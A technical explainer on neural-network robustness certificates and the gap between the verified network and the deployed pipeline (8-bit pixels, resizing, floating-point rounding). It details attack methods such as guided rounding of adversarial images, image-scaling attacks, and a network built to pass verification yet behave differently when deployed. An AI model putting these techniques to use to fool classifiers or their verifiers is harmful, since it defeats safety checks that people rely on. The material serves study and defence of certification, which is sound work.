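# Robustness certificates and the deployed input pipeline: pixel quantization, resizing, compression and floating-point execution

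## What does a robustness certificate claim, and what does a running classifier compute?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network assigns the same class to a particular input, such as a photograph, and to every other input within a stated distance of it. Interest in such proofs grew out of the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the network changes its answer. Many defences against them rest on experiment alone, and attackers who study a defence can often get round it, according to *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of the field (Li, Xie and Li, 2020). A certificate covers every alteration within the stated distance, including those that no known attack would find.

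The proof concerns a function on real numbers, but a deployed classifier is a program that reads a file or a camera signal, decodes it, resizes it, rounds it to 8-bit pixels, rescales the values and runs the network in limited-precision arithmetic. Whether the proof also holds for the program depends on each of those steps and on which of them an attacker can influence.

### The certificate

Write f for the network, a function that takes a list of real numbers x and returns one score for each class. The network's answer is the class with the highest score, written argmax f(x). A certificate for x with radius ε is a proof of the following statement:

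for every real x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x).

The double bars stand for a distance, which for images is usually either the ℓ∞ distance (the largest change to any single pixel value) or the ℓ2 distance (the Euclidean length of the whole change). The inputs within ε of x form a norm ball, and ε is the certified radius. Some definitions, including the one in Jia and Rinard's *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), also require every pixel value to stay between 0 and 1.

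The statement is only about whether the network's answers agree with each other, so a network can have a valid certificate for a photograph that it mislabels. Li and colleagues use a stricter version, in which the answer must also match the true label.

Certifiers usually work with the margin f(x′)_c − f(x′)_j, the score of the predicted class c minus the score of a competing class j, rather than with the argmax directly. If the smallest margin in the ball is positive for every competing class, the prediction cannot change inside the ball. Certification thus becomes a minimization problem, and a proven positive lower bound on each minimum is enough to certify the prediction.

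A certifier is sound if every input it certifies is robust, and complete if it certifies every robust input. When an incomplete certifier fails to certify an input, either an adversarial example exists or the certifier's bound was too loose to rule one out. An unsound certifier is worse, because it can falsely certify an input that has a differently classified neighbour inside the supposedly safe region.

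Exact solvers encode the whole network as a set of logical or linear constraints and search for the input with the smallest margin. They are complete in theory, but the problem is NP-complete, and their worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

Bound methods give up exactness for speed. Bound propagation starts from the range of values each input can take and pushes these ranges, or linear inequalities that describe them more tightly, through the network layer by layer to compute a lower bound on the margin. Many current tools add branch and bound, which splits an undecided problem into smaller ones and tries again. α,β-CROWN works this way, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took first place in the field's annual contest. Another method needs less computation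 and uses a Lipschitz constant L, an upper bound on how much the margin can change per unit change of the input. If the margin at x is 3, L is 5 and ε is 0.5, then no input in the ball can lower the margin by more than 2.5, which leaves the margin positive and certifies x. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that this check takes milliseconds per input.

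*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) studies randomized smoothing, which replaces the network with a new classifier that labels many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this smoothed classifier and holds with a chosen high probability, say 99.9%, because it is computed from a finite sample of noise.

### One photograph, from file to answer

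PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, has an image library called torchvision. Its documentation page *Models and pre-trained weights* includes a short program that classifies a portrait of the computer scientist Grace Hopper using ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Torchvision offers two sets of trained weights for ResNet-50, and the discussion below uses the preprocessing listed for the older set.

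The photograph starts as a compressed JPEG file. A decoder turns it into a grid of 517 by 606 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 939,906 whole numbers between 0 and 255. The program then shrinks the picture until the shorter side measures 256 pixels and the longer one 300. It uses bilinear interpolation, which makes each new pixel a weighted average of old ones. These averages are seldom whole numbers, so the library rounds them back to 8-bit values. Finally, a central crop keeps a square of 224 by 224 pixels and discards the rest, about a third of the shrunken picture, before the image reaches the network.

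Next the program divides every value by 255, which puts it between 0 and 1. It then normalizes each colour channel by subtracting a fixed mean (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green, 0.406 for blue) and dividing by a fixed standard deviation (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225). A red value of 128 becomes 0.502 after the first division and about 0.074 after normalization. The resulting array of 150,528 numbers is the network tensor. ResNet-50 performs roughly four billion arithmetic operations on it, normally in 32-bit floating point, and produces a thousand scores. The program reports the class with the highest score.

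According to PyTorch's documentation, there is no standard way to preprocess inputs. The right method can vary even between two sets of weights for the same architecture, and the wrong one can produce incorrect outputs. Two systems that run the same certified network may therefore classify the same file differently.

### Four differences between f(x) and r(P(s))

Let s be the source image the system receives, P the preprocessing map that turns it into the network's input tensor, and r the program that runs the network. The deployed system computes r(P(s)), but the certificate is about f(x).

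In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) define the deployed network as a function of the input, the weights and the environment, which includes the hardware, number format, software optimizations and order of operations. When that order can vary between runs, they treat the output as a set of possible results. Jia and Rinard note that the usual definition of robustness refers to "the network" without specifying the computation down to the last bit. They ran the first layer of one network on the standard test set of handwritten digits, using five convolution implementations available to PyTorch, two for CPUs and three for GPUs. Although all five count as the same function f, different implementations usually produced different patterns of error.

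Suppose a certifier reports that the margins of f are at least m > 0 throughout a ball around x = P(s). An attacker who can replace s with any source image s′ from some set cannot change the deployed answer if three conditions hold, each of which can fail separately: P(s′) always lies inside the ball, rounding shifts the margins by less than m at every such P(s′), and m is a correct lower bound.

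The difference in possible inputs is the mildest of the four. A certificate covers every real-valued x′ in the ball, while an 8-bit file can only encode multiples of 1/255. The certificate remains sound because it covers every input in the ball that a file can encode. It may lose completeness, however, because a certifier may fail to certify an input due to a real-valued tensor that no file could produce.

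Preprocessing changes what the radius measures, even when it is only normalization. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.137 on the network tensor above allows a change of eight whole grey levels in red but only seven in green and blue, because the three standard deviations differ. Resizing also changes the dimension of the space, from 939,906 numbers to 150,528, so a ball around the network tensor does not correspond to a ball of the same radius around the source image. Someone has to work out which changes to s keep P(s) inside the certified region, because a certificate for f alone does not include that information.

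Rounding during execution shifts the network's scores away from those of f. For most inputs the shift is tiny compared with the margin, but a certificate can rest on an arbitrarily small margin, and then even a tiny shift can change the predicted class. Rounding can also produce a tie, since a score difference that is negative in exact arithmetic may round to zero, as Szász and colleagues note.

The certifier is also a computer program, and if it rounds its bound m in the unsafe direction, the certificate may be false even for the ideal function f. Jia and Rinard point out that the mixed-integer linear program solvers used by many exact verifiers typically compute in floating point and do not try to model real arithmetic exactly. Murray treats rounding in the network and rounding in the certifier as separate problems, and they are, since fixing one does not fix the other. A certifier that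 calculates with exact fractions computes a trustworthy m, but m still describes f and not r. Szász and colleagues report that people often misunderstand them on this point. They call a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the exact network and practically sound if it correctly bounds what the deployed program outputs, and they prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

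### Where the attacker acts

How much each difference matters depends on where an attacker enters the pipeline. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) divides an image classification system into a sensor, a preprocessing module and the classifier itself, and treats an attack's strength as depending on which of these the attacker can reach.

Some systems accept a tensor directly through a programming interface. P is then not applied, so the certificate and the attack concern the same space. The attacker is also no longer limited to 8-bit values. In the upper half of the scale from 0 to 1, about 65,800 distinct 32-bit floating-point numbers lie between one grey level and the next, and an attacker who wants to exploit rounding can try any of them. Much research on attacks assumes this kind of access without saying so. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective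 and efficient* (2019) separates the preprocessor from the network and observes that earlier work on attacks through interfaces typically ignored preprocessing. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found the same omission in tests of attacks built on one network and tried on another. When its benchmark restored each target's default resizing and cropping, the targets looked less vulnerable.

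An attacker who uploads a file can reach the classifier only through P. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) defines the attacker's goal as finding an image z within ε of x, measured before preprocessing, such that F(T(z)) differs from F(T(x)), where F is the classifier and T is the preprocessing step. P restricts this attacker because pixel values must be whole grey levels and resizing may average out a careful perturbation. But it also gives the attacker new options, because the attacker chooses the file's dimensions and encoding. In an image-scaling attack, which *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) describes, a large image that looks harmless becomes a different image when it is shrunk.

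The third place an attacker can act is the scene, for example with a sticker on a road sign or a printed pattern on a shirt. Light from the scene passes through a lens, a sensor and the camera's processing before a file exists, so the attacker cannot set individual pixel values, and the change that reaches the network varies with distance, angle and lighting. A norm ball describes such changes poorly. A small sticker that a person would barely notice may alter a few hundred pixels by a hundred grey levels each, far outside any usual ℓ∞ radius.

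Jia and Rinard consider an even stronger adversary, who supplies the network's weights as well as its inputs. This is realistic when a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a model from an outside party. Such an adversary could build a network that behaves well under verification but differently in deployment.

### Floating-point arithmetic

Rounding errors follow definite rules, and the arguments about certificates depend on those rules. In the tutorial *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Goldberg remarks that many people consider floating-point arithmetic esoteric, although almost every programming language has a floating-point type.

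A binary floating-point number has the form s × 2^e, where the significand s holds the digits and the exponent e sets the scale. The 32-bit format uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the significand, and an implied leading digit brings the precision to 24 binary digits. The 64-bit format has 53 binary digits of precision. Because the number of digits is fixed, the gap between neighbouring numbers widens as the numbers grow, doubling at each power of two.

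When the exact result of an operation falls between two representable numbers, the machine normally picks the nearer one, and in a tie the one whose last binary digit is zero. The largest relative error this can cause is the unit roundoff, u. For a single operation, Murray uses the standard model

computed result = exact result × (1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u,

together with a tiny absolute error for products and quotients very close to zero, and on condition that the result does not overflow the format.

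| Format | Binary digits of precision | Unit roundoff u | First whole number it cannot hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 11 | 2^-11, about 0.0005 | 2,049 |
| 32-bit | 24 | 2^-24, about 0.00000006 | 16,777,217 |
| 64-bit | 53 | 2^-53, about 10^-16 | 9,007,199,254,740,993 |

Szász and colleagues illustrate the effect of precision with the sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. In the 32-bit format, the next number above 2^24 (16,777,216) is 16,777,218, so 2^24 + 1 lies exactly halfway between two representable numbers. It rounds down to 2^24, and the subtraction leaves 0. The 64-bit format represents 16,777,217 exactly, so the same sum, taken in the same order, gives 1.

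The order of addition has an equally large effect. If the 32-bit machine computes 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 instead, the large numbers cancel before it adds the 1, and the answer is 1. The two sums are equal in exact arithmetic, but floating-point addition is not associative, so a long sum has no single correct floating-point value until the order of addition is fixed.

Neural networks consist largely of long sums, in which each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the products. Every addition can round. For a sum of n products, the model that Murray uses bounds the relative part of the error by γ times the sum of the products' absolute values, where γ = (1 + u)^n − 1, or roughly n × u when that is small. The bound holds for every order of addition. Each score in ResNet-50's last layer is a sum of 2,048 products, for which γ is about 0.00012 in 32-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, n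 × u reaches 1 and the bound is no longer useful. If large positive and negative products nearly cancel, the sum is small but the bound on its error stays large. The 2^24 example shows the same effect on a smaller scale. These are worst-case bounds, and Murray observes that, compounded through the layers, they can far exceed the errors that a network actually incurs.

Rounding affects certificates in two ways. First, it begins before the network runs. Once the program divides pixel values by 255, only black and white among the 256 grey levels have exact floating-point values, because 1/255 has an endlessly repeating binary expansion. Second, rounding can make the outputs for two inputs differ by a fixed amount, however close the inputs are. Murray therefore argues that the floating-point execution of a network is not a Lipschitz function, so a somewhat larger constant cannot repair a Lipschitz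 certificate and the rounding error needs a separate bound.

### The "implementation gap"

In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) call part of this problem the implementation gap, meaning the difference between the network a developer trains and the one a verifier checks. Verifiers usually read networks in ONNX, a common file format for exchanging models between frameworks. A developer trains a network f, converts it to an ONNX object f*, and gives f* to the verifier. The format provides no way to translate f* back to f, yet most publications on verification assume without comment that a guarantee about f* also holds for f.

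The paper traces the mismatch between the verified network and the deployed one to several sources. Conversion to ONNX is largely manual and nobody verifies it, so the network being verified may differ from the trained one before any rounding takes place. Most verifiers reason about real numbers, while implementations use floating-point or integer types. Most importantly, an ONNX file does not specify the order of operations. Parallel hardware may add a sum in varying orders, and a runtime library may choose among several convolution algorithms according to the workload or merge neighbouring layers for speed. Mathematical libraries also round functions such as the exponential differently. To show that these effects add up, the paper cites one study that found a 2.9% difference in accuracy between repeats of the same training run on different platforms, and another that found a 6% difference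 across whole image-recognition pipelines, including camera noise and image processing. Neither figure isolates the effect of rounding in a fixed, trained network, which is normally far smaller, so they are better evidence that platforms affect accuracy than that certificates fail.

In this scheme, resizing and normalization fall under the "embedding gap" between the objects a system handles and the vectors its network receives. One of the paper's examples is an input with the values Yes and No, encoded as 0 and 1. Verifiers commonly let it range over the whole interval from 0 to 1, which admits meaningless values such as 0.97. The 8-bit grid has the same problem, with 256 permitted values instead of two. For r(P(s)), the embedding gap therefore covers the possible inputs and the preprocessing, while the implementation gap covers the arithmetic of r. Cordeiro and colleagues compare eight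 existing tools and credit only one, the specification language Vehicle, with addressing the embedding gap even partially. They credit six, not including α,β-CROWN, with some progress on the implementation gap.

Verification standards have since begun to make the mismatch explicit. The second version of VNN-LIB, the language for writing verifier queries, lets users state which number type they mean. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, include a special type called "real". By choosing it, the user permits the solver to treat the network as a function on real numbers and accepts that the result may be unsound for the program that runs. They argue that excluding solvers that reason this way would be as undesirable as hiding the problem, because so many do.

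The gap affects how the VNN-COMP contest judges conflicting results. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated constraints by a small tolerance. This enlarged the region being checked, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Ladner and colleagues write that in 2026 a counterexample's input had to satisfy the constraints exactly, and the organizers ran the network on it with one fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software. If the outputs met the conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool still earned its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. The organizers concede that their reference run also has finite precision, and that any verdict on inputs very close to a decision boundary depends on the implementation.

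## What does a certificate over real numbers say about 8-bit images?

In exact arithmetic, a certificate over real numbers also holds for 8-bit images, because the 8-bit images within ε of a picture are a subset of the certified ball. Floating-point execution can make the certificate false. Murray obtained false certificates between pairs of 8-bit images, though only after altering the network's weights to produce them.

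The 8-bit grid can still make a certificate weaker than its radius suggests, and it can cause a verifier to fail to certify inputs that are safe in practice. A more serious problem arises when the attacker perturbs the image before the system rounds its pixels.

### Which images a radius contains

On the scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring grey levels are 1/255 apart, or about 0.0039. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 is 25.5 grey levels, so each 8-bit pixel value can change by up to 25 levels in either direction. Raising the radius to 0.101 adds no 8-bit images, because a change of 26 levels requires a radius of 26/255, or about 0.102. An ℓ∞ ball with a radius below 1/255 contains no 8-bit image except the original, so a certificate at that radius can be correct for the network and still give no protection against someone who uploads 8-bit files.

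Under the ℓ2 distance, the attacker has a budget of squared changes. If pixel value i moves by d_i grey levels, the distance is

√(d_1² + d_2² + … + d_n²) / 255.

A certificate of radius 36/255, or about 0.141, covers every image whose squared changes, measured in 8-bit levels, add up to at most 36², or 1,296. Within that limit, an attacker can change one pixel value (one colour channel of one pixel) by 36 levels, or 1,296 values by one level each. A 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, and a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528.

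| ℓ2 radius | Budget of squared grey levels | Share of a 32×32 colour image that can move one level | Share of a 224×224 colour image that can move one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 1,296 | 42% | 0.9% |
| 72/255 | 5,184 | all | 3.4% |
| 108/255 | 11,664 | all | 7.7% |
| 1 | 65,025 | all | 43% |
| 1.5 | 146,306 | all | 97% |

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, plot two networks' predictions around one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary ResNet-56's prediction changes at an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, equivalent to changing some 320 pixel values by one 8-bit level each. A network built to have a small Lipschitz constant has a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same photograph, which is enough to cover a one-level change in all 3,072 values at once.

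Benchmark radii are often whole numbers of grey levels, such as an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, so many images lie exactly on the boundary of the ball. Whether a program counts them as inside depends on rounding, because 32-bit arithmetic cannot store most multiples of 1/255 exactly. When a pixel value moves from level 127 to level 129, the two stored numbers differ by about 0.00784317, slightly more than 2/255 (0.00784314), so the new image falls outside the ball. When the value moves from 128 to 130, the difference is slightly less than 2/255 and the image falls inside. The results differ because the spacing of floating-point numbers doubles at one half, which lies between levels 127 and 128.

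Jia and Rinard guarded against this kind of ambiguity in their attacks on a verifier by requiring each altered image to pass the distance test both in the network's 32-bit format and after conversion to the 64-bit format that the verifier's solver uses. A program that handles only 8-bit images can avoid the problem by comparing whole numbers. One can also certify at 2.5/255, which contains the same 8-bit images as 2/255 but keeps them away from the boundary, although some inputs will fail certification at the larger radius.

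### Refusals caused by inputs that no file can hold

A verifier searches the whole real ball, so it may fail to certify an image because of a counterexample with a pixel value of 87.4 grey levels, even if every 8-bit image in the ball keeps the original class.

How many certificates are lost in this way depends on the shape of the ball and of the network's margin. If the margin is a linear function of the pixels and the ℓ∞ radius is a whole number of grey levels, none are lost, because the smallest margin lies at a corner of the ball and every corner is an 8-bit image. A neural network is not linear, so its smallest margin can lie between 8-bit images. In an ℓ2 ball, even a linear margin usually has its minimum at a point that is not an 8-bit image. Users can avoid some of the loss by choosing an ℓ∞ radius that is a whole number of grey levels. A radius of 0.1, for example, is 25.5 grey levels,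 so the verifier searches half a level further in every direction than it would with 25/255, and the extra region contains no 8-bit images.

Checking every image in the ball would remove the loss, but there are far too many. A 28 by 28 greyscale digit can have 3^784 neighbours within one grey level, or about 10^374. Enumeration does work for networks with only a few inputs. In Jia and Rinard's *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021), the system rounds each input to a grid before passing it to the network, and the verifier runs the network on every possible combination. This verification is sound and complete, and because the verifier can run the deployed program itself, the result also accounts for that program's rounding errors. Jia and Rinard recommend the method where the grid is fine enough for the application and small enough to enumerate, which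 excludes photographs.

A solver can instead treat each pixel value as an unknown whole number and reason about all of them together, but this does not make the problem easy. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2020) proves that verification is PSPACE-hard for networks that compute in integers and have input constraints on individual bits. PSPACE-hard means at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that includes all of NP. The weights and activations in that result are also integers, so it does not establish that restricting only the input to a grid makes verification harder.

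### What rounding does to an adversarial image

Attack research gives some indication of how often a real-valued counterexample has an 8-bit counterpart nearby. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) searched for adversarial examples over real-valued pixels, then rounded the results. Rounding slightly weakened the attack, and where necessary they repaired it with a greedy search that changed one pixel value at a time. They observed that rounding rarely matters when an attack changes every value by 10% of the scale, but they could not ignore it for their own, much smaller changes. According to *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019), the problem arises because an attacker who works on the network behind the normalization step obtains a real-valued array, which changes when it is converted to an image and normalized again.

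Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, read 25 papers on adversarial attacks from computer-vision conferences in 2019 and found that 88% of them left out the conversion and produced arrays that were not images. They objected that this misjudges the attacker's access, because an attacker might have an exact copy of the network and feed it any numbers, but the target system accepts only files. They added that checking whether an input lies on the grid would have blocked most of the attacks in that literature.

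They explain why ordinary rounding does so much damage. The fast gradient sign method, an early attack, moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount. If that amount is below half a grey level, rounding restores the original image exactly. If it is between half a level and one level, rounding increases it to a full level, which can nearly double the change.

For attacks that change different pixels by different amounts, the effect of rounding depends on the average size of the change. Let ρ be the Euclidean length of the perturbation in grey levels. When ρ is large, rounding adds an error with a mean square of 1/12 to each of the n pixel values, so the expected squared length grows from ρ² to ρ² + n/12. This formula fails for small perturbations because most of the individual changes are less than half a level and round to zero, which shortens the perturbation. In a 299 by 299 colour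 image, this happens when the root-mean-square change is below about 0.28 of a grey level. Image size also matters, because an ℓ2 perturbation of fixed length spread over a 224 by 224 image changes each value by only a seventh as much as on a 32 by 32 image.

Bonnet and colleagues tested several attacks on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Against ResNet-18, a fairly small network, rounding to the nearest level ruined all four attacks they compared. They then chose more carefully between the two whole numbers on either side of each real pixel value. Their method minimizes

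squared distortion + λ × classifier loss,

where a lower loss means that the network is further from the correct answer. The gradient gives an estimate of how each choice affects the loss, so the method can decide every pixel value separately. A search over λ then finds the smallest distortion that still fools the network, which took at most 18 runs of the network per image. With this procedure the attacks succeeded almost as often as they had without any rounding, and the fast gradient sign method succeeded more often.

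One of their examples is a photograph of a baseball, attacked with projected gradient descent, an iterative method. After ordinary rounding, ResNet-50 still classified the picture correctly. After guided rounding, it classified the picture as a golf ball, with a root-mean-square change of 0.51 grey levels instead of 0.31. For a network trained to resist attacks, the perturbation of the same photograph was almost 10 grey levels and plainly visible, yet ordinary rounding undid that attack too. This is probably because an attack tuned for the smallest possible change stops just across the decision boundary, where a slight disturbance can move the image back across.

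Later work extended guided rounding. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) allows more than two whole numbers for each pixel value. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to choose the rounding direction and adds a second step for images on which the attack still fails.

These results suggest that needless refusals are not very common in verification. A real-valued counterexample often stops working after ordinary rounding, but a different 8-bit image at about the same distance usually fools the network. The evidence comes from success rates over many photographs, so it doesn't show whether this holds for an input that fails verification by a very small amount. To check one such input, a user can apply guided rounding to the verifier's counterexample and run the network on the result. If the class changes, the refusal was justified for 8-bit images as well.

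### A certificate that depends on the grid

The 8-bit grid can also help certification. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, use it to make randomized smoothing deterministic. They measure distance in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.

Ordinary smoothing adds random noise to the pixels. Levine and Feizi instead draw a random splitting point s_i for each pixel value, uniformly between 0 and 2λ, where λ sets the noise level. In the simplest version, λ is at least 0.5. If s_i is below 1, it splits the range from 0 to 1 into two intervals, and the method replaces the pixel value with the midpoint of the interval that contains it. If s_i is 1 or more, the method replaces the value with 0.5, which carries no information about the original.

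Two images produce different results at pixel value i only if s_i falls between their two values there. This has probability |δ_i|/(2λ), where δ_i is the difference between the values. The probability that the results differ anywhere in the image is at most the sum of these terms, which is the ℓ1 distance divided by 2λ. The share of votes for any class can therefore change by at most r/(2λ) between two images at ℓ1 distance r. If the winning class leads the runner-up by a share g of the votes, the answer cannot change within an ℓ1 distance of λ × g.

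This argument adds up probabilities, which doesn't require the splitting points to be independent. One random number can therefore set all of them, with a fixed offset for each pixel value. On 8-bit images, the splitting points only need to lie halfway between grey levels, which leaves 2λ × 255 possible settings. Levine and Feizi run the network on every setting and compute the vote shares exactly. With independent splitting points, the number of settings would grow exponentially with the number of pixels.

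At the highest noise level tested, this takes about 3,100 runs of the network per image, compared with 100,000 random samples for the best earlier ℓ1 method. The average time on CIFAR-10 fell from 13.44 seconds to 0.41. The certificates also hold with certainty instead of 99.9% confidence. At an ℓ1 radius of 4 (a total change of 1,020 grey levels), the share of test images both classified correctly and certified rose from 27% to 36%. Part of the improvement at high noise levels came from the new type of noise, which is easier for a network to learn from, rather than from the exact count.

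*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 81% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3, compared with Levine and Feizi's 43%. However, it estimates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network around each input, so its figures, unlike an exact count, depend on that approximation.

Levine and Feizi's theorem applies only to inputs whose pixel values are whole grey levels. Their splitting points lie halfway between grey levels, so the method treats a fractional pixel value as if it were rounded to the nearest level. An attacker who can submit real-valued arrays can therefore move a value by slightly more than half a level and get the effect of moving it a whole level. Against that attacker, the certificate still holds at half its stated radius, because rounding a change to the nearest whole level can at most double it.

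### When the attacker acts before the rounding

In many systems the attacker changes a signal before a rounding step, Q. The signal may be light falling on a camera sensor, or a picture that the system resizes and then converts back to 8 bits. The certificate, however, describes a ball around the image after Q.

Rounding is discontinuous. A signal of 99.4999 grey levels becomes 99 and one of 99.5001 becomes 100, so an arbitrarily small change before Q can become a whole level after it. Q has no finite Lipschitz constant, so a user cannot allow for it by multiplying the certified radius by some factor.

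For the ℓ∞ distance the damage is small. Let a and b be the values of one pixel in two signals, measured in grey levels, with b the larger, and let t be the difference between them. Write ⌈t⌉ for t rounded up to a whole number, so that b ≤ a + ⌈t⌉. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, and adding a whole number before rounding has the same effect as adding it afterwards. It follows that

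Q(b) ≤ Q(a + ⌈t⌉) = Q(a) + ⌈t⌉.

The change after rounding is thus at most the change before it, rounded up to whole grey levels. A certificate with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 on the rounded image covers every change of up to 2/255 in the signal. A radius of 0.1 equals 25.5 levels, but the certificate covers signal changes of only up to 25 levels, because a change of 25.5 can become 26 after rounding and exceed the radius. This assumes that exact halves always round in the same direction. Under the common rule that rounds them to the nearest even number, 0.5 becomes 0 and 1.5 becomes 2, so a change of one level can become two.

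The ℓ2 distance is much more sensitive, because small errors accumulate over all the pixels. Each rounding error is at most half a level, so rounding can alter the difference between two values by at most one level. Across n pixel values, these alterations form a vector no longer than √n grey levels, and the triangle inequality gives

‖Q(b) − Q(a)‖₂ ≤ ‖b − a‖₂ + √n/255,

where a and b now stand for whole images on the scale from 0 to 1. For a 224 by 224 colour image, √n is about 388 and the added term is about 1.52. An attacker can come as close to this limit as desired if every value in the original signal lies just below a halfway point, since a minute brightening of the whole picture then raises every pixel by one level.

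Few current certificates have a radius as large as the rounding term, 1.52. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports results for networks with up to two billion parameters, designed to have a small Lipschitz constant. On ImageNet, the best of these networks correctly classify and certify 41.2% of test images at a radius of 36/255 and 22.4% at a radius of 1. The rounding term is almost eleven times the first radius and one and a half times the second. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) compares randomized smoothing methods on ImageNet at radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, all below 1.52.

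Individual images can have larger certificates. Smoothing certifies a radius of σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the winning class's share of the votes and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A radius of 1.52 requires about 94% of the votes with σ = 1 and about 99.9% with σ = 0.5. The rounding term is smaller for small images. It is 0.22 for a 32 by 32 colour image, so a certificate at 108/255, or 0.42, still leaves a radius of about 0.21 for changes made before rounding. Hu and colleagues certify 55.8% of CIFAR-10 test images at 108/255 when they add synthetic images to the training data.

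The worst case requires an unusual signal, but rounding can also enlarge the ℓ2 change considerably for ordinary signals. Suppose that the fractional parts of the pixel values are spread evenly between one grey level and the next. A value that changes by t levels, with t below 1, then crosses a halfway point with probability t, so rounding raises its expected squared change from t² to t. If every value in a 224 by 224 colour image rises by a hundredth of a grey level, the ℓ2 change before rounding is 0.015. After rounding, about 1,500 values have moved by a full level and the ℓ2 change is about 0.15. This is outside a certified radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), so the certificate no longer guarantees that the classifier gives the same answer, although it may well do so.

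The bound is much better if the original picture is already on the grid, for example when an attacker alters an ordinary 8-bit photograph and sends the real-valued result to a service that rounds its inputs. Rounding then removes changes of less than half a level and at most doubles larger ones. The ℓ2 distance after rounding is therefore at most twice the distance before it, so a certificate with radius 36/255 covers every alteration of up to 18/255.

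## How can resizing change what the network sees?

Rounding moves each pixel value by at most half a grey level. Resizing can change far more, because several common methods compute the smaller picture from only a fraction of the original's pixels. An attacker who alters just those pixels can control the network's entire input, while the full-size picture still looks like the original to a person who opens the file.

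### Downscaling as a weighted sum

A downscaling program computes each pixel of the small image as a weighted sum of pixels in the large one. For a single row of pixels,

d_p = Σ_u w(pβ − u) × s_u,

where s_u is the source pixel at position u, d_p is output pixel p, and β is the scaling ratio, meaning the source length divided by the output length. The function w, called the kernel, supplies the weights, which add up to 1. The program centres the kernel on one point of the source row, adds up the weighted pixels under it, and moves β pixels along for the next output pixel. Most libraries also shift these points slightly so that the centres of the two images line up. For a whole picture, the program usually treats the rows first and then the columns.

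If the kernel is narrower than β, resizing skips some source pixels. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) show in *Adversarial Preprocessing* that a kernel of width σ uses at most a share (σ/β)² of the source pixels when both sides shrink by the same ratio. They inspected three image libraries and found that OpenCV and TensorFlow kept the bilinear and bicubic kernels at a fixed width however much the image shrank. Pillow widened these kernels in proportion to β, which is a form of anti-aliasing. All three also offered area scaling, which takes the unweighted average of each β by β block.

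| Method | Kernel width at a ratio of 4 | Source pixels used |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 in 16 |
| Bilinear, fixed width | 2 | at most 1 in 4 |
| Bicubic, fixed width | 4 | up to all, very unevenly |
| Bilinear, anti-aliased | 8 | all, in overlapping windows |
| Area | 4 | all, equally |

Suppose a system shrinks a picture from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224 with the nearest-neighbour method. The source has 802,816 pixels and the output has 50,176, each copied from a single source pixel. The other 752,640 source pixels have no effect on the output. An attacker can therefore set every number in the network's input tensor by changing only the copied pixels, which make up 6.25% of the picture.

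Bicubic scaling is only a partial improvement. When its kernel is centred midway between pixels, the common version gives each of the four central pixels a weight of about 0.32 and each of the other twelve a weight of at most 0.04 in absolute value.

Quiring and colleagues explain the weakness through the sampling theorem, which says that regular samples determine a signal only if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. Below that rate, fine detail can appear in the samples as a different, coarser pattern, called aliasing. Anti-aliasing blurs the fine detail before sampling. Without this blurring, an attacker can add detail that turns into a chosen picture when the image is sampled at exactly the system's rate.

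### Hiding one picture inside another

*Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) gave an early description of the image-scaling attack, and Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, wrote it as an optimization problem. Let S be the picture a person should see, T the small picture the network should receive, and Δ the change to S. The attacker solves

minimize ‖Δ‖₂ subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ τ,

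with every pixel value of S + Δ between 0 and 255. Xiao and colleagues set the tolerance τ to 1% of the scale, so each output value could miss its target by about two and a half grey levels.

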